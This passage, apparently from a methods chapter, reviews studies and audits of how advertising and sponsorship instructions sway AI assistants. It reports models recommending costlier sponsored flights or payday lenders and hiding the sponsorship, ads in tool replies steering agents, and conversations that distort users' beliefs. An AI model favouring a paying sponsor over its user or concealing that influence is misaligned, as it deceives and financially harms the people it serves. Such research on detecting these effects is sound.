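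A follow-up experiment stated the money directly. Wu and colleagues told the models how much the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the website would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here $c_n$ and $c_s$ are the prices of the ordinary and the sponsored flight, $w$ is the user's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A large $\beta$ means the model responds strongly to the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth. For example, an extra $750 is three-quarters of a $1,000 balance but less than 1% of $100,000. A large $\gamma$ means the model responds strongly to the commission. Before fitting, the researchers rescaled both terms so that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would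 be comparable.

Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their responses to the commission were less consistent. Some models recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, so a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more often.

The factorial design also made it possible to measure the effect of reasoning separately for wealthier and poorer users. When models reasoned before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight 17.5 points more often to wealthier users (±10.4) and 9.0 points less often to poorer users (±10.5), though the fall for poorer users could be due to chance. Averaging the two groups gives a rise of about 4 points, which could suggest that reasoning made hardly any difference.

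Adding a sentence that instructed models to act only in the customer's interest shifted most of them in the expected direction. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight much more often under nearly every added instruction, even one to consider only the customer, and in many cases they did so more than 90% of the time. An operator that added such a sentence as a safeguard without testing it could have made the problem worse.

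In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. On average, 65% of the answers that did so failed to disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to make these judgements, and a replication has since shown how much the results depend on the choice of grader.

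### What happened when others repeated it

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had also tested. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment and randomised the user type, reasoning setting and prompt wording across them. The 100 trials are enough to estimate a model's overall rate, but each combination gets only about eight, too few to estimate how these factors interact.

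The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time overall, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to wealthier users, though only three of those gaps were statistically significant on their own. When Maier and colleagues varied only the stated wealth and commission for GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the same pattern as the original. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7. The direction of the main findings therefore holds on other models.

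The size of the rates matches less well than Maier and colleagues claim. Their main evidence is that their value of $\alpha$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, is within four or five points of the original 0.86. However, their 0.81 is in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and corresponds to a probability of 69%, while the original 0.86 seems to be a probability already. Another table in Wu and colleagues' paper gives nearly the same figure, 0.85, and labels it a probability. The column that contains 0.86 also gives 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus, whose choices the equation fitted perfectly. If that 0.00 were in log-odds, Claude would have chosen the sponsored flight half the time, and no equation could have predicted its choices perfectly. If the original 0.86 is a probability, the two results are 69% and 86%, a gap of 17 points.

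The results for GPT-4o differ more. Maier and colleagues measured an overall rate of 45%, compared with 77% with reasoning and 100% without it in the original study. The comparison is rough because the original figures come from the experiment that stated the user's wealth. They suggest, plausibly, that OpenAI changed the model behind the name "gpt-4o" between the two studies.

#### The grader can move the result

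Maier and colleagues had two grading problems that would not have been visible in a table of results. Their first attempt produced a sponsored rate of only 4.7% because they had limited the grading model to 64 tokens, and it used them all on hidden reasoning before it reached a label. In the second case, the grader could read the assistant's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so it recorded that the assistant had disclosed the sponsorship even though the user would have seen no disclosure.

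After the repairs, three grading models labelled the same 1,000 answers and produced sponsored rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. The 24-point spread between graders is larger than the gap between rich and poor users in the original study. Two graders labelled about a third of answers as hiding the sponsorship, while the other labelled 5% that way. The original 65% for hidden sponsorship is therefore much less reliable than the counts of which flight a model chose.

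Comparing two conditions is safer, provided that the grader makes similar mistakes in both. But in some tests those mistakes can't cancel out. In one, a user in financial trouble asks for advice, and the system prompt tells the assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this is necessary for the user's benefit. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested here except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time. Maier and colleagues report that the two OpenAI models did so in 200 out of 200 answers and the others in 958 out of 1,000.

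The replication counted these answers by searching for keywords, one of which was "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against payday loans would count as promoting them. Maier and colleagues inspected 30 random replies and concluded that the overcount was below 2%. A sample of 30 is too small to show that, because even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 10%.

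#### What the request for a table changed

Maier and colleagues also tested a step users could take themselves, by adding a sentence to the user's message that asked for a neutral comparison table of the flights first. The sponsored rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models, and this time the choice of grader hardly affected the result.

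They compared answers in pairs, with and without the sentence. In 465 of the 1,000 open-weight pairs, only the answer without the sentence recommended the sponsored flight, and in 6 pairs only the answer with it did. The fall of 45.9 points is $(465-6)/1000$. If the pairs are independent, the margin of error is ±3.2 points, which is reasonable for a claim about these ten models. But the fall ranged from 17 to 81 points across the models. Treating each model as one data point, as with the 20 shopping requests, gives a margin of ±14 points, which is better for a claim about similar models in general.

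The paper's title overstates the table's role, because the added sentence also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. In a separate condition, Maier and colleagues asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, and the rate fell to 2.4%. They did not test a request for a table alone. The experiment supports the claim that a user can largely cancel this sponsorship instruction by saying how she wants the choice made. Because Maier and colleagues too kept the sponsorship instruction in every condition, they could not measure how much of its effect the added sentence removed.

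### An advertisement before a medical question

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues did include a condition with the influence switched off. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes how they gave 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic identical clinical cases, either alone or immediately after a clearly labelled advertisement for a real drug. Physicians prepared the cases, according to UA.News' *Study*. The advertisement described the drug but did not tell the model to recommend it.

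The study consisted of four experiments with 33 scenarios and 258,559 responses. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that when models had to recommend one of four named drugs, they chose the target drug 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. The advertisement produced this 12.6-point increase without giving the models any instructions.

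That average covers models that responded very differently. Inc. Russia reports that in a preliminary version of the study, the shift was 29.8 points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's. In four combinations of model and scenario, the advertisement raised the rate at which the model chose the drug from 0% to 100%. A quarter of a million responses make the average very precise for these cases, but the number of cases, 33, matters more for a claim about medical questions in general.

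The advertisement had little effect where the evidence was against the product. The researchers found no clear change in how often models endorsed supplements or chose an advertised drug that was a poor option. Advertising did shift the choice among acceptable treatments. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* points out that an answer can therefore be medically appropriate and still reflect the advertisement. An evaluator who only asked doctors whether each answer was sound would miss this influence.

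The models in Wu and colleagues' study, by contrast, often recommended an option that was clearly worse for the user's finances. One likely reason is that developers train models to follow the system prompt, whereas an advertisement is only text to take into account. But the two studies also differ in subject, models and stakes, so confirming this would require a factorial test that varied both the source of the promotion and the quality of the product.

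Only 29.9% of the written responses revealed the influence by mentioning the advertisement. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for the others. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the first, because the researchers did not randomise which drug the model chose. An answer that recommends a drug tends to list its advantages, so some of the gap would probably appear without any advertisement.

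### From the laboratory to a product

The main objection to applying these results to products is that the researchers wrote the prompts and placed the ads themselves. If ChatGPT's ads are as separate from the model as OpenAI says, the 12.6-point figure doesn't apply to them, because the study put the ad in the model's input. The figure is more relevant to ads that users share through "Ask ChatGPT". Inc. Russia notes that the researchers tested the models' reactions, not the full advertising systems of commercial chatbots.

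Wu and colleagues' set-up is closer to an assistant that a travel or shopping company runs itself, since such a company could put a similar sentence in its system prompt, though it is unknown whether any does. Their prompt was a few sentences long, whereas a real one may contain many other rules, and they did not test retrieval, tools or stored memory. Two rewordings of the sponsorship instruction made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the result does not depend on one phrase, but a real product would differ from their set-up in much more than wording. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

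Even so, such tests measure susceptibility, which is most useful to know before a product exposes anyone to the influence. A company deciding whether to let advertisements into the model's input can't learn the risk from a product that keeps them out. The drug study gives it a reason to exclude them, or at least to run the same test on its own model first. Omar and colleagues recommend that developers test their systems with and without advertisements.

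That reply is convincing but incomplete, because a product could favour a sponsor more strongly than a test shows. Wu and colleagues used a mild suggestion, and an operator could write a firm order. They also didn't test other ways to favour a sponsor, such as training the model to do so. A low result is also limited to the conditions tested. The shift of about 2 points in Anthropic's models applies to a labelled drug advertisement before a clinical case, and is little evidence of how those models would treat a sponsorship instruction from an operator.

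Laboratory effects also still need weighting by how often each situation occurs in real use:

$$\text{effect in use} = \sum_s p_s\,\Delta_s$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the laboratory effect for one type of conversation and $p_s$ is that type's share of real conversations. Suppose a product placed drug advertisements in the model's input, and the advertised drug was one of several good options in 10% of medication questions. If the effect was 12.6 points in those questions and zero in the rest, the overall effect would be about 1.3 points. This calculation is valid only if the product responds as the laboratory version did, which has to be tested on the product itself, and if the 10% is measured from real conversations.

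## Auditing live products from outside

A journalist who suspects that the shopping assistant promotes the Larkfield more heavily to wealthy users can test this by posing as users, even though she can't edit the system prompt. She opens accounts that appear to belong to richer or poorer people, asks the same questions from each and compares the answers. The answers come from the real product, with its hidden instructions, catalogue and commissions in place. But she can't keep the rest of the system constant, so she needs a way to tell a real difference between accounts from noise.

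### Twin accounts

The auditor first chooses the queries, which limit what the audit can find. She then creates accounts that match in age, country and subscription but differ in apparent income, which she conveys through something the product can read, such as a postcode, a phone model or an earlier conversation. For each account, she also sets up an identical twin. Any difference between twins comes from chance, such as random sampling or an operator's trial that happens to include only one of them. She sends all the requests at the same time, because otherwise a price change at noon could look like a difference between the accounts tested in the morning and those tested in the afternoon.

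Suppose one wealthy-looking account gets the Larkfield in 34% of answers and one poorer-looking account in 28%. If identical twins often differ by 7 points, she has found nothing yet. With $n$ pairs of twins, whose results are $a_i$ and $b_i$, she can estimate how much a single account varies by chance:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)^2$$

The 2 appears because each gap includes chance variation from two accounts. If she averages $m$ accounts in each group, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of $\pm\, t\,s\sqrt{2/m}$, with $t$ from standard tables as before.

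*From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used this design on TikTok. The researchers ran 56 automated accounts in March and April 2026 and recorded about 80,000 videos, 30% of which were ads. In the first of their two studies, some of the 32 accounts only scrolled, while others liked, commented on or shared about one video in ten. Two accounts shared each combination of behaviour, age and name. Between accounts, the researchers deleted the app's storage and reset the phone's advertising identifier to make TikTok less likely to link them.

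Ads made up 25.7% of videos for accounts that only scrolled, 25.9% for those that commented, 30.8% for those that liked and 35.2% for those that shared. Sabri and colleagues report the figure for every account, so we can calculate the gaps between identical accounts. These average 2.6 points, but two identical accounts for a 26-year-old "Jacob", both of which commented, got 27.6% and 20.7%. From the 16 pairs, $s$ is about 2.5 points, and with eight accounts per behaviour the margin is ±2.6 points. The effects of sharing (9.5 points) and liking (5.1 points) are clearly larger than this margin, but the effect of commenting is not.

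If the audit had used only one account per behaviour, it could have found that liking videos either raised or lowered the share of ads, depending on the account. The second copy of "Jacob" that only scrolled got 20.2% ads, and the second copy that liked videos got 36.6%, a rise of 16 points. For "Michael", aged 46, the same comparison gives a fall of 3 points.

Twins also varied about twice as much as they would have if each video had been an independent draw. Feedback may be part of the reason, since accounts that interacted with more ads got more ads. But an account that sees more ads also has more to like, so the correlation doesn't show which came first. Whatever the cause, the accounts are the data points, as the 20 requests were in the laboratory example.

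Sabri and colleagues' second study, with 24 accounts, is weaker. Ads made up 33.9% of videos on the cheapest phone, 31.5% on the middle one and 29.1% on the most expensive. They conclude that more expensive devices received fewer ads, but price had no statistically significant effect in their regression. They also used only one phone model per price band, so any difference could be due to the phone's maker or age rather than its price.

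The auditor must also decide what counts as an ad. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired accounts of minors and adults with the same interest, gender and location, and classified 7,095 TikTok videos over ten days. They found no sign that the ads TikTok sells followed the minors' interests, but promotional videos by influencers and brands did, most strongly when the creator had left off the commercial label. With only three pairs of accounts, the size of that effect is uncertain. Still, an auditor who counted only the ads TikTok sells would have missed this pattern, and one who counts only the labelled cards below ChatGPT's answers could make the same mistake.

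A product's explanation of its own behaviour is a poor substitute for an outside audit. Sabri and colleagues ignored TikTok's "About This Ad" notes partly because earlier research had found that up to 40% of TikTok's explanations for recommended videos were wrong. TikTok told one account that had never commented on anything, "You commented on similar videos". A writer for AdExchanger asked ChatGPT about its ads, and OpenAI said the answer was wrong.

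### What memory adds

Twin test accounts are harder to keep identical in an assistant. Sampling is partly random, so their answers differ from the first question, and if memory is on, those answers can influence later ones. If personalisation is on, OpenAI also uses an account's history to choose its ads. An account's twentieth question about mattresses therefore goes to a slightly different system from its first.

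The journalist can open a new account for each question, which is slow, or ask the questions in a random order, which spreads the carry-over evenly across them but doesn't remove it. She can also switch memory off, but then she is auditing a version of the product that many people don't use.

To test memory, she first has to build it up. She might use half the accounts to chat for a week about ski trips and a new kitchen, and the other half to chat about bus passes and overtime. She then turns memory off on half of each group and uses every account to ask for a mattress recommendation in a new chat. Suppose the first group is recommended the Larkfield more often than the second, by 12 percentage points with memory on and by 2 with it off. The 10-point difference is the part that depends on memory. The remaining 2 points could come from chance or from something she failed to match between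 the groups.

The invented histories can also switch the ads off by accident. The Czech newspaper Metro reports that in a test by Marketing Miner, a Czech marketing company, a single mention of a personal health or money problem, such as "My back hurts", stopped ads for the rest of the conversation.

### Who gets ads in ChatGPT

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran the first academic audit of ChatGPT's ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used neighbourhood data to create 91 test accounts representing people of different incomes and racial groups, and used 335 prompts. They recorded 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a test set that reuses their data, reports a total of 127,801 conversations in the United States, so at most 2.8% of conversations contained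 an ad.

Accounts from lower-income areas were more likely to get ads. The odds of an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income (an odds ratio of 0.98). Over a $50,000 difference, this compounds to $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, so an account from the richer area would have roughly a third of the odds of one from the poorer area. The 0.98 is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so the result could range from 0.28 to 0.47.

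Lurie and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI targets poorer people. Advertisers' choices or differences between the accounts' conversations could also produce the pattern. For questions about income, the sample is also 91 accounts rather than 127,801 conversations. They found no significant relationship with race, but they warn that their sample was too small for this to be conclusive.

They also found that ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers. This supports what OpenAI says about labelling and placement but doesn't test the claim that ads don't influence the answers.

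Marketing Miner reports that in 89% of consumer conversations, the advertiser was not one of the brands that ChatGPT had recommended. This figure needs a baseline before it can be taken as reassuring. One could pair each answer with an ad from a different conversation about the same product, such as mattresses, and count the matches. If 11% of these shuffled pairs also matched, the real match rate would be no higher than chance.

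### Why the ad counts disagree

Marketing companies have published their own counts of ads in ChatGPT, most of them much higher than 2.8%. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* is the largest count of purely commercial prompts. Search Engine Journal points out that SE Ranking sells a tool for tracking such ads. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) used the marketing platform Evertune. *ChatGPT Ads Went From 0.03% to 14% Overnight* (Garg, 2026) counted ads on prompts that Writesonic tracks for its customers. The Star-Telegram published a smaller test by a company called Floodlight. No independent researcher seems to have checked any of this vendor data.

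| Who counted | What they asked | Where and when | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 335 prompts, in 127,801 conversations | United States, published August 2026 | At most 2.8% |
| Evertune | 12 categories, over 400,000 responses | Published June 2026 | About 13% |
| Writesonic | Customers' tracked prompts | May 26, 2026 | 14.1% (47.7% in the US) |
| Floodlight | 550 prompts, mostly about shopping | One free account, May 18 to June 4, 2026 | 16% |
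| SE Ranking | 50,006 commercial prompts | United States, July 23, 2026 | 25.9% |
| Marketing Miner | 3,600 queries, three times each | Czech Republic | 74.7% |

These figures differ in date and country, but the choice of queries probably explains much of the spread. Marketing Miner found ads on 67.5% of purely informational queries ("what kinds of mattress are there?"), 75.3% of comparison queries and 81.4% of queries close to a purchase. Its headline figure of 74.7% equals the simple average of these rates, so Marketing Miner seems to have given each type equal weight, but real users won't divide their questions so evenly. Evertune's rates ranged from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads expand as more brands and trigger patterns emerge* reports that words such as "best" and "new" tended to bring up ads.

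None of these lists is a sample of what people actually ask. Suppose 5% of conversations are about buying something, and 26% of those contain ads. If no other conversations contain ads, the overall rate is 1.3%. If 3% of the others do, the overall rate is about 4%, and most of the ads appear in conversations that SE Ranking didn't test.

Comparisons between products can also be confounded. SE Ranking found ads on 28.7% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT and 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. Search Engine Journal notes that SE Ranking chose the AI Mode queries because they triggered text ads in Google, and collected the AI Mode data 23 days before the ChatGPT data. The difference could come from the products, the queries or the dates.

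SE Ranking's relevance check is more useful because it includes a baseline. It compared each ad with its own prompt and with randomly shuffled prompts, and 14.35% of ads were no closer to their own prompt than to the shuffled ones. This rate depends less on how often ads appear, but it still depends on the mix of topics. It was 2.6% for pets and 54.2% for news and politics.

### Ads that the model reads

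Advertising can reach an AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks with other software, by a more direct route than the cards below ChatGPT's answers. Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which lists the available tools, describes each one and specifies the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool, such as a mattress search, and fills in the inputs, such as a budget of $800. The agent's software sends the request and adds the server's reply to the model's input. If the reply puts the Larkfield first because its maker paid, the model processes that ranking with the rest of its input, and the user sees only the model's response.

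Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how common this is. In November 2026 they looked for servers wherever setting one up leaves a public trace, including package registries, logs of web security certificates, MCP directories and configuration files on GitHub. They also went through 173 advertising networks that target agents and chat apps. They found 332,130 endpoints, of which 101,363 were open and answered. A language model wrote test queries for tools that only read data, so that the test wouldn't buy or change anything. Of the servers tested, 79,892 returned something usable.

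The researchers searched the servers' descriptions and replies for signs of advertising, then had language models grade 14,558 of the servers. An item counted as an ad only if there was evidence of a paid relationship, such as a "sponsored" mark or an affiliate link, which contains a code that earns someone a commission on a sale. Two graders agreed on ads in the replies of 226 servers and on signs of advertising in the descriptions of 495. These groups shared 142 servers, so the total is 579, or 0.57% of the open endpoints. Among packages that people install on their own computers, 52 of 122,656 (0.04%) served ads.

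The 0.57% is a share of servers and counts each one equally, regardless of how many users it has, so it doesn't measure the share of agents' conversations that contain ads. Pouryousef and colleagues call their measurements a lower bound because they saw only servers with a public trace and couldn't access the 159,724 endpoints that require a login. Extrapolating from their graded sample, they estimated that 496 servers return ads, more than twice the 226 they had confirmed, though that estimate relies on a single grading model's labels.

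#### Who put the ads there

Removing duplicates left 5,163 ads to trace. The server's owner had inserted 2,807 of them (54.4%). Another 205 (4.0%) came from outside services or third-party content, and the remaining 2,151 (41.7%) had no identifiable source.

An affiliate code shows who earns the commission, but not who added the link. Suppose a reply contains a Larkfield link with a commission code. The server's owner may have added the code, or it may already have been in a product feed the owner buys or a web page the server copied. The reply looks the same in all three cases. To attribute an ad, Pouryousef and colleagues needed further evidence, such as a redirect through the owner's own website or a statement by the owner about earning commissions. They hadn't recorded the data the servers received from outside services, which would have settled many cases.

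The owners' share is 54.4% if they inserted none of the unknown ads and 96.0% if they inserted all of them. So owners insert most of the ads in either case, provided that the known attributions are right. The share from advertising networks and other outside sources could be anywhere from 4.0% to 45.6%.

Affiliate insertion was far more common than paid placement, which the researchers found on only 9 servers, but an affiliate link does not necessarily change the recommendation. A server may list mattresses purely on merit and add a commission code to every link. The owner then earns money without favouring any brand, which is not commercial influence by the definition used here.

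#### Repeating the query

To find out whether the ads depend on the query, Pouryousef and colleagues tested 171 tools with a version of the twin design. They queried each tool on two topics, with each topic in two forms, such as "mattress" and "buy mattress online". They sent all four queries in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, with a new session every time. They then compared the ads in pairs of replies using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ads two replies share divided by the number of distinct ads across both. If two replies contain three ads each and share two, the similarity is $2/4 = 0.5$.

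Repeating a query exactly produced ads with an average similarity of 0.938, so chance accounts for very little of the variation. Similarity fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the intent did. These averages include two very different groups of tools. Changing the topic had no effect on the ads in 45% of tools but replaced almost all of them in 29%.

The test shows that the ads depend on the query, but perhaps not that anyone targets them. A search tool that adds a commission code to every product would show the same drop, because different queries return different products. Comparing the unpaid results in the same way would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers compared only the ads.

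#### What the label says

Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label. For this part, the researchers checked all 6,499 ads, including duplicates, for five kinds of disclosure based on American and European rules. Of these ads, 30.0% named the advertiser, 28.7% stated the commercial relationship, and 42.2% had none of the five disclosures. Almost two-thirds of the links had hidden destinations. The researchers didn't open any links, because a click can cost an advertiser money.

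Explicit disclosure appeared in 16.4% of the servers' replies to commercial queries, where the user wants to buy something, and in 7.6% of replies to general ones. The difference arose because commercial queries bring up ads from different tools, and those tools label more of their ads. When the researchers compared the two kinds of query within the same tool, the difference vanished.

The scarcity of labels limits how far one laboratory result applies to real agents. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" tag, but this effect depends on the tag being present. Even where a label exists, the model may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues examined only the server's reply, so nobody knows how often the label reaches the user. They propose adding a standard marker for each paid item to MCP. The agent's software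 would show this marker to the user regardless of what the model writes.

### The audited product and the one people use

Researchers often test models through the developer's programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, instead of through the consumer app. The API costs less and is easier to automate, but it can leave out the app's system prompt, memory, shopping tools and ads, and may run a different version of the model. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* describes a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University in which 8 of 13 models favoured more expensive products for richer user profiles. OpenAI responded that the version of ChatGPT in the test differs from its consumer shopping product. That is a fair objection to applying the result to the shopping product, but it is not evidence that the product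 treats rich and poor users alike.

An auditor can check this for her own question by sending the same few hundred queries through both the API and the app. If both recommend the Larkfield equally often, and twins on each route vary by similar amounts, she has some reason to use the API for the rest. She should repeat the check for each new topic, because a shopping tool may run for only some of them.

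An auditor's results can depend on whether she records the app's network traffic or what appears on screen. Marketing Miner found that for many sensitive queries, ChatGPT picked an ad and sent it to the browser, but hid it before the user could see it. A script that reads the network traffic would count those ads even though they wouldn't appear in a screenshot.

Location can change the result just as much. Writesonic found ads on 14.1% of responses overall and 47.7% of US responses on the same day. Auditors can route their traffic through other places, but platforms check for mismatches. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used American internet addresses for its accounts, and TikTok banned one account whose address appeared to be outside the country.

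A product can also change while the audit is running. Writesonic's rate jumped from 0.03% to 14.1% on May 26. Floodlight's test ran from May 18 to June 4, so if the jump was in ChatGPT and not in how Writesonic recorded it, Floodlight's 16% averages two very different periods. And if Floodlight tested one product category after another, mattresses could seem to attract more ads than car seats only because they were tested later. Sending the requests for all categories at the same time avoids this problem, but the overall rate still goes out of date quickly. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) revised its figures upwards after about two weeks.

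Terms of service are another obstacle because they commonly forbid automated use and false identities. A company can close the test accounts, and the researchers may face legal risk. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) says most audits take place from outside because of legal limits and a lack of cooperation from platforms. Enforcement can also distort the results. If a platform removes the most active test accounts, the remaining ones will resemble less active users. Sabri and colleagues had planned to test accounts that follow other users, but dropped this after TikTok blocked the device from following anyone.

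A real person's past is the hardest thing for a test account to imitate. An auditor can give the account a week of invented chats, but not years of purchases elsewhere. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели* describes a test by the news site 404 Media, which found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers and show ads to the matching ChatGPT users, as long as a list has more than 25,000 matches. A mattress chain could use this to reach customers who bought a bed from it ten years ago. An account that a journalist opened last week with a new email address would not see that ad.

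## Learning from recorded conversations

A company's logs contain conversations with real users, who have histories that test accounts mostly lack. The price-comparison company records every conversation with its shopping assistant, including many with users who really wanted a mattress. An analyst with access to these logs can estimate how often a behaviour occurs and what share of conversations each type makes up. She needs those shares to weight effects measured in the laboratory. But she sees only the combinations of influences that happened to occur, so to work out which influence caused a recommendation, she has to make assumptions that an experiment would not require.

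### From raw logs to labels

The conversations an analyst excludes from a sample determine whom the results describe. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and took one message from each. They excluded deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and users who had opted out of model training, had given an age under 18 or were not logged in. Such exclusions protect users, but they can also remove the evidence an evaluator is looking for. For example, someone who felt cheated by a recommendation may be more likely to delete the conversation.

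The next step is to remove identifying data. OpenAI used one model to strip out personal details and another to label the messages, so none of the researchers read them. In Anthropic's system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model summarises each whole conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio's groupings matched the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing.

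Clio's minimum group size can hide rare behaviours. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information could leak from Clio, gives the example of Clio dropping a group with fewer than 50 conversations. Suppose the shopping assistant disguises a sales pitch as medical advice in 35 of every 100,000 conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations would contain about 35 cases, too few to appear in the results. The analyst would need a larger sample, or a grader that checks each conversation for this behaviour.

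Chatterji and colleagues' grader was a small OpenAI model, which read each sampled message with up to ten earlier ones. They compared its labels with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.83 for whether a message concerned work and 0.56 for its topic. It was 0.14 for whether the user seemed satisfied, which a larger model classified. The annotators barely agreed with each other on satisfaction either (0.20), so a better model might not help. Evaluators could have the same trouble deciding whether a recommendation is pushy.

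### What the company studies found

Chatterji and colleagues labelled ChatGPT messages by what users wanted. They found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Their topics include products for sale, so evaluators can use this method to set the weight for shopping conversations, but it can't show what ChatGPT recommended.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, labelled the assistant's side. They took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on judgement more than fact. A model then listed the values that each answer expressed, such as professionalism or transparency, and found 3,307 in all. To see which values went with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of conversations with both, $O$, with the number they would expect if the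 two were unrelated, $E$:

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the overall shares of the value and the task. The same formula works for mattresses. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 conversations mention back pain, and the assistant recommends a firm mattress in 2,000. If these were unrelated, about 200 conversations would have both. If 260 do, $r$ is $60/\sqrt{200 \times 0.9 \times 0.8} = 5$, far more than chance would usually produce. With ten times as many conversations and the same percentages, $r$ would be almost 16. A large $r$ is therefore strong evidence that two things go together, but doesn't mean that one has a large effect on the other.

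Huang and colleagues found that Claude often echoed the user. People who mentioned authenticity tended to get answers that stressed it. Their words could have influenced Claude, but they may also have brought different tasks, such as writing a personal letter, that call for authenticity whether or not the user mentions it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied "disempowerment potential", meaning the possibility that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect her own values. The study sampled 1,499,397 consumer Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". Severe reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of all sampled conversations,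 or about 1,140. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trained on such ratings might unintentionally encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to bring out the behaviour, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose from increasingly large sets of answers. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the sets grew. For this preference model at least, users' ratings were a poor guide to what training would reward.

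| Study | Influences the data recorded | Influences missing or constant |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | User's messages, date, plan, country, age group | System prompt; ads, which had not begun |
| Huang and colleagues | User's task and stated values; model | System prompt; commercial arrangements of other operators |
| Sharma and colleagues | User's messages, topic, signs of vulnerability | System prompt; commercial arrangements of other operators; the user's other conversations |

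The biggest gap in these studies is that they leave out operators. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers, including everyone who builds products on Claude through its API, and the two later Claude studies also cover only Anthropic's own consumer app. None of the three would include a shopping assistant that another company had built on Claude, so they can't show how a sponsorship note affects such an assistant's behaviour.

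OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a similar series that now runs to September 2026, includes data from the Free and Go plans after they began showing ads. It breaks messages down by topic, plan, country and age group, but not by whether the user saw an ad. OpenAI presumably has that information, so it could compare users who saw ads with those who didn't.

### Public collections and who is missing

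Outsiders rarely get company logs, so many use public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one, *WildChat*, by offering people free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to record the conversations. The first release contains a million conversations, along with the time, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of their internet address. The collection can also be used for replay.

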